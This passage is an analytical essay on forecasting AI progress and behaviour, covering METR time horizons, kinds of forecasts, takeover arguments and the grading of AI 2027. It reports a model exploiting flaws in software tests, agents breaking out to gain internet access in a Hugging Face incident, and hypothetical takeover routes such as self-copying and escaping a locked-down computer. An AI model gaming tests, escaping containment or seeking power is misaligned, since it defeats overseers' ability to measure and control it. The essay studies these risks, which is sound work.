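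METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long and puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the tests. METR (2026) detected this behaviour more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, and it considered no figure in the range reliable.

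In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities with five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model on a limited budget. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Someone who lets an agent work unsupervised may need it to succeed 99 times out of 100, but METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 99 per cent gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but a curve fitted around 50 and 80 per cent is a poor guide to near-certainty. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, but they start from a much lower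 level.

All these figures also come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. The chance that an agent would do a five-minute job properly in a real office is therefore probably lower than 91 per cent.

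## Published forecasts about AI: which kinds have held up

METR's time-horizon curve predicts a model's results from earlier results, without assuming anything about the model's aim. Many published forecasts about AI rely on other things, such as a supposed aim, a law of physics, or the forecaster's failure to think of a way around some obstacle. The table sorts forecasts into seven kinds, illustrated with invented examples. Real forecasts often combine several kinds, and each part needs its own evidence.

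| Kind | Example | What it rests on | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | "It will copy itself to a rented server, then bribe a technician" | Finding the agent's own plan | Weak for the decisive moves of game programs; none for a superhuman agent in the wider world |
| Result, given a known aim | "Stockfish will beat me" | All four conditions for an outcome forecast | Strong in chess; none for superintelligence |
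| Lower bound | "It will do at least as well as the best plan I can see" | The agent overlooking nothing the forecaster can see | Good for chess engines, mixed for AI agents |
| Means useful for almost any aim | "It will try to get more computing power" | Many aims calling for the same means | A few partial cases |
| Limits | "Nobody can aim a pinball through 20 bounces" | Physics, mathematics or chaos | Good where people know the laws well |
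| Trends in scores | "The best model will score 40 per cent by December" | Past progress continuing | Often close on benchmarks, worse on revenue and dates |
| No visible way | "It can't do that, because I see no way" | The forecaster's imagination | Some clear failures; nobody has counted the successes |

Vingean uncertainty counts against forecasts of the route an agent will take and against "I see no way" forecasts, because both require the forecaster to search for plans as well as the agent does. It supports forecasts of results, lower bounds and common means, but only under some or all of the four conditions. It has no bearing on forecasts of limits or trends. Clever players do no better than stupid ones with a ball that nobody can aim, and test scores can keep rising whether or not anyone understands the models. A correct forecast of a limit or a trend is therefore no evidence that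 smarter agents' outcomes are easier to predict.

### Naming a route, and failing to find one

A forecast of the route is a series of action forecasts, so each added step makes the whole forecast less likely to be right. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are right is 11 per cent. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, contains far more than ten details. It follows a fictional company whose AI systems take over its research and then become superintelligent. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote it, accepts in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones.

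Describing a route can also show that a result is achievable. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describes how AI systems might take power from people and what advantages they might have in areas such as hacking and persuasion. A real takeover would probably look different. But if even one of these routes would work, and an AI could find and follow it, readers have some reason to take the possibility of a takeover seriously. Specialists could remove that reason by showing that none of the routes would work, but this would not prove a takeover impossible.

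A failed search for an escape route is weaker evidence that none exists when the searcher is more likely to miss one. Suppose a security engineer thinks it equally likely that an agent does or doesn't have a way out of a locked-down computer. She looks for one and finds nothing. If she had a 90 per cent chance of finding a real one, the probability that one exists falls from 50 to 9 per cent. If she had only a 20 per cent chance, it falls only to 44 per cent. Vinge's Principle gives her a reason to expect a low chance of finding one when the agent is much smarter than she is.

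Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes problems where we can learn more from a failed search. It calls a problem rich if extra computing power keeps finding better solutions. Noughts and crosses isn't rich, because a player can explore all of it. A problem also isn't rich if it has only one good solution and nothing nearby hints at where it is. Guessing a long random password is roughly like this, since a guess with most of the characters right looks no better than any other wrong guess. A superior agent would have little advantage over a person at guessing, but it might still persuade the owner to reveal the password, and Arbital counts human psychology as a rich domain.

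*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made that January, including one that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After a run of news about AI proving obscure theorems, its author thought this prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous on a closer look. The prediction may have been based on AI's past performance as much as on being unable to imagine how AI could succeed, so it is only a rough test of forecasts made for the second reason.

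Confident forecasts of success have failed too. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a 60 per cent forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025, and an offer by the programmer Victor Taelin to bet that his company would by then have a program that proved theorems as well as he did. Neither prediction came true. Anyone who predicted failure in both cases was right, but perhaps only because most bold forecasts with short deadlines fail.

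### From a known aim to a result or a lower bound

The forecast that Stockfish will beat an amateur meets all four conditions: Stockfish's aim is known, it has enough ability, a win is possible, and the forecast describes the result broadly. The amateur can make this forecast without foreseeing any winning line.

To put a lower bound on an agent's chance of success, a forecaster needs to see a plan. Suppose she finds one with a 60 per cent chance of achieving the agent's aim. An agent that knows everything she knows could adopt it, so its chance should be at least 60 per cent. If the agent can also recognise the cases in which her plan would fail, and has an alternative that works in half of them, its chance rises to 80 per cent. She can't name the alternative, and she would often be wrong if she predicted that the agent would follow her plan. But if the agent departs from her plan, she has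 reason to expect that it will do better.

The condition on ability is demanding here. According to Arbital, an agent can use at least any tactic a human can think of if it is efficient relative to human civilisation, which means roughly that people can't predict any mistake it will make. This requires much more than outperforming people on average or in one field. The agent's aim must also be known, since a plan is only good for some purpose, and the plan must be available to the agent from where it starts. Breadth follows automatically, because "at least as well" includes every better plan.

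Chess engines come close to meeting these conditions. A club player who sees a forced checkmate for Stockfish can safely predict that it will win. AI agents have been much less dependable. Many did not edit the saved position in Palisade's chess experiment, or submit the hidden text they already had in ExploitGym, even though an observer could see those plans.

One commenter on Arbital's page complained that its discussion of safety switches between extremely powerful agents and systems that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The complaint matters because the lower bound is sound for extremely powerful agents, but for an uneven system, a forecaster has to ask whether the system is good at the things her plan requires.

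### Means that suit many aims

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different aims will often pursue the same means, such as money, computing power or staying switched on. Suppose a forecaster considers ten aims equally likely, and eight of them call for more computing power. She can be 80 per cent sure that a capable agent will seek it, but only 10 per cent sure of any particular aim. Arbital therefore says we may be surer of an agent's instrumental strategies than of its goals.

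She is surer of this step than of the end, which is consistent with Vingean uncertainty. "Gets more computing power" is an intermediate outcome that covers renting it, stealing it and building it, and she may have no idea which of these the agent will choose.

Arbital illustrates convergence with the example of a giant alien machine. People who found it might guess from its metal pipes that the builders wanted something that would keep its shape, and from its superconducting cables that they wanted to move energy efficiently. Even without knowing what the machine was for, the finders could conclude that intelligent beings had made it, because these parts would be useful for many purposes.

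The finders infer an intelligent maker from the means it used. That inference can be strong even when a forecaster's inference, from the maker to the means, is weak. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in a thousand alien machines contains superconducting cables, and one in a billion natural objects does. Finding the cables multiplies the odds of an intelligent maker by a million. But someone who knew only that aliens had built a machine, and forecast that it would contain such cables, would be wrong 999 times in a thousand. To forecast the means, we also need to know that most makers would choose them.

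A forecaster can predict what an agent will do without knowing its aim only if she has reasonable estimates of how likely each possible aim is. The means she expects it to use must also be available to the agent and worth the time and resources they take. A program that has to translate a letter by noon gains nothing from a power station that would take years to build. Yampolskiy goes further and claims that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals, which reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. The translation program is a reason to doubt this, because becoming more intelligent takes time and resources that a short task may not justify.

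The break-in at Hugging Face is the best real example so far, because internet access and a way to communicate would have helped the agents with many aims besides passing a test. In Christiano's reading, the incident unfolded almost as an attempt at takeover would. The main differences, which are large, were that the agents did not come to treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The agent that ended its run early at its peers' request also did the opposite of what one would expect from a general drive to keep running.

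### An ending without a path

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the boldest use of Vingean uncertainty in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

1. People can't predict Stockfish's moves, but they can predict that it will beat them.
2. An AI that is much better than people at predicting and steering the real world will likewise reach the result it steers towards.
3. Developers who train AI by anything like present methods can't choose that result precisely, so the AI will probably end up with aims that nobody intended.
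4. Hardly any of those aims would keep people alive, because the AI could use the matter and energy they depend on, and might see them as a threat.
5. So if anyone builds such an AI by such methods, everyone dies.

Only the first two steps use Vingean uncertainty. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the book's website, says that smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This claim doesn't specify the destination. The third and fourth steps have to do that, and they depend on how training works and on instrumental convergence. Someone could therefore accept everything the page says about Stockfish and still reject the conclusion.

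The most obvious difference from chess is that the rules of chess fix the aim. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's robot in the maze shows how hard it can be to know what a trained system is aiming for. Yudkowsky and Soares see this uncertainty as part of the danger, since they only need to forecast that the aim will be one of the many that leave no room for people. Their reply is fair, but it relies mostly on there being many such aims, and training doesn't pick evenly from all possible aims. A system trained on human writing and human approval might well pick up some concern for people, or aims it can satisfy with few resources. Nobody has measured how often such aims would be safe in a system powerful enough to act on them without restraint.

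Chess also has a closed set of rules. Stockfish's opponents know all of them, though they can't work out everything that follows from them, whereas people don't know all the rules of the real world. Arbital treats this ignorance as an advantage for the smarter side and concludes that people can't easily set a low ceiling on the AI's success.

This reply seems only half right, because open rules give a superior agent more to discover, but thinking alone may not be enough to discover it. Every fact about chess follows from the rules, so a computer can find better moves by calculating. Finding out whether a new drug is poisonous may require experiments, which take time, need equipment and can attract attention. An AI could design and interpret experiments better than people do, but we can infer little from its advantage in chess about how fast it could complete them.

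The third difference is the starting position. Stockfish begins a game with as many pieces as its opponent, while an AI may begin on computers that other people own and can switch off. Arbital answers that a superhuman Go player might beat the best human even after giving them a two-stone handicap. It suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might take over the stock market in a month starting with $1,000, or defeat the world's combined armed forces with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start.

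These examples show what Arbital's contributors mean by a large advantage, but they aren't evidence that any AI would have one. We know how large a disadvantage skill can overcome in chess only from the results of handicap games, and nobody has comparable results for an AI against a society. The AI's handicap may also shrink before any contest begins, because companies are already giving AI agents computers, money and access to other firms' systems.

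The argument therefore justifies a conditional forecast. If an AI has an aim that conflicts with human survival, enough ability to overcome all opposition, and a starting position from which it can do so, people should expect to lose even if they can't describe how. The fact that AI beats people at chess doesn't settle whether those conditions will hold. The prediction of human extinction can't build up a track record, because nobody would be alive to check it if it came true. Researchers can still use weaker systems to test the argument's claims about training.

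### What no player can predict

Physical limits allow forecasts about an agent of any intelligence. Heninger (2023) works through an example with an idealised pinball table in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an article for the research group AI Impacts. The table is flat and frictionless, with three round disks arranged in a triangle. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible, and nobody touches the ball after the launch.

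Suppose the ball's path misses the centre of a disk by a distance b. The ball strikes the disk, which has radius R, at an angle θ to the line through its centre, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path changes this angle by db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R. Reflection doubles the change. If the next disk is at least a distance L away, the error when the ball gets there is at least

(2L/R) × db.

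With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at every bounce. After 12 bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, becomes 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting much further, because measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

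More skill helps less and less. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after about four bounces, and a player a million times more precise can follow it for only eight or nine more. So we can predict that a superintelligence will not reliably aim a ball through 20 bounces on this table, even if we know nothing about its methods.

Heninger draws the wider conclusion that nobody can plan a consistently good performance in a system they can't predict. Readers objected to this much more than to the calculation. One reader of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that a limit of 12 bounces doesn't tell us how well anyone can play pinball, and asked whether a limit of 120 would have changed the conclusion. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos stopped an AI from achieving its goals, it should stop people too, yet people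 achieve a great deal.

On the idealised table, the player can't correct the ball's path, so a limit on prediction is also a limit on control. With flippers, the player can make small corrections instead of predicting far ahead. Heninger himself writes that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back, avoiding the part of the table where its motion is chaotic. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made the same point about weather, which people cope with partly by predicting it and partly by building things that work in any weather.

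*The Power of Intelligence* adds that a chaotic system's statistics may be predictable even when nobody can predict what it will do next. Those statistics are enough for a casino owner to make money from roulette. The limit on predicting single bounces in pinball is solid, but the step from there to a limit on what an AI could achieve rests partly on "I see no way", and the flippers give a player a way to influence the ball's path.

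Other limits are less certain. Yampolskiy cites an argument from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens in so large a universe. If faster-than-light travel were possible, aliens could have reached us more easily, and their absence would be even harder to explain. This is weak evidence that no agent, however intelligent, will travel faster than light. It usefully supplements the argument from known physics because it does not depend on our present theories being complete.

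### Panels and benchmark scores

Most forecasts with a published record are about trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who forecast results for the end of 2025. Many were fairly new to AI research, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the actual results on five benchmarks. A score of 1 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems, matches the performance of human experts.

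| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close to the actual results. Some forecasts look slightly better than they were because the survey updated several starting scores after OpenAI announced o3, raising FrontierMath to 24 per cent and SWE-bench Verified to 71.7 per cent. A few people forecast an average RE-Bench score above 1.82, the highest that the tasks' estimated maximum scores allow. They could have avoided this mistake by checking the scoring rules, without knowing anything about AI.

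The same people did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. Epoch AI suggests that they had less high-quality data to extrapolate from for such effects.

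Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent each time, but three related questions provide little evidence about forecasting skill.

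The weapons forecast resembles "I see no way" because the forecasters had a good reason to rule out one path but underestimated another. Many argued that a model would struggle to devise a truly new threat, and Epoch thinks they were right. But a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold by helping people with basic training create a known type of threat.

Expert panels have also tended to expect too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast a score of 14 per cent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and the actual score was 33 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies mostly expected slightly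 too much. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on world politics, so this is another case where a track record did not carry over to a new kind of question.

A trend forecast can also fail because of one bad number. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when transformative AI would arrive was close on spending and on the price of computing power. But according to a passage quoted by a commenter under a copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she assumed algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about an old image-recognition task, where most of the easy improvements had already been made. She had said that the rate of algorithmic improvement was the part of the model she was least sure of.

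Choosing the wrong tasks can cause the same type of error. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, up from an earlier expectation of about four times. A curve fitted to one set of tasks had not shown how much longer the time horizons were on another.

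### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 lets us compare numerical forecasts with descriptive ones from the same people. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had also written a scenario in 2021 for the following five years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that scenario was mostly right, though it predicted American limits on chip exports to China for 2024 and AI's first win over people at the board game Diplomacy for 2025, and both happened in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that had not happened.

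*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events. The AI Futures Project, which produced both, calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace. The overall figure was about 0.65, but most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

Some of the numerical forecasts were too high and others too low. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than forecast. METR's 80 per cent time horizon advanced at 1.04 times the pace of one of the project's trajectories and 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory in the project's original graph, although that graph contained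 an error.

The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. The mean rises to 0.75 if all 15 predictions count equally, but the graders averaged by category because seven of the predictions concern computing power. The newsletter Second Thoughts published the criticism that the figure depends too much on benchmarks and data centres and captures little of what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's co-authors replied that revenue, a fairly practical measure, was ahead of the forecast.

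The descriptive predictions did better partly because they were easier to satisfy. The scenario described AI agents as impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and its account of how companies train models was already true when it appeared, as the graders admit. It also predicted that companies would update models "frequently", a word that one reader complained was undefined. Descriptions that contained numbers could be wrong. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the graders put the real lead at zero to two months. The graders had also written the forecasts. So the comparison mostly confirms Lifland's remark about vagueness. It is poor evidence that broad outcomes are easier to predict when an agent is smarter, partly because none of the 2025 predictions concerned an agent smarter overall than its forecasters.

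A July update to the grading put the pace at about 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80 per cent interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

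In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI had caused most of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027 on this one measure. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November at under 4 per cent. All of these forecasters now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

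Lifland and colleagues treat a result with a probability of under 4 per cent as a sign that the model was wrong, though it could be bad luck. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, whose lower end would imply a much smaller change. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He also thinks many forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what the AI companies were already saying. He notes that when people extrapolate exponential growth, small changes in its acceleration can move the predicted dates a long way.

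Nobody can yet grade the forecasts that would test Vingean uncertainty most directly. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the path to superintelligence, lists the predicted intelligence explosion of 2027–29 and the superintelligence of the 2030s as pending. AI 2027 also describes what superhuman systems do, and those events are still in the future. Its claims about whether those systems share people's aims may take longer to grade. As one reader of the grading pointed out, people can check a benchmark score on a set date, but they have no agreed measure of whether a model is aligned until something goes wrong.
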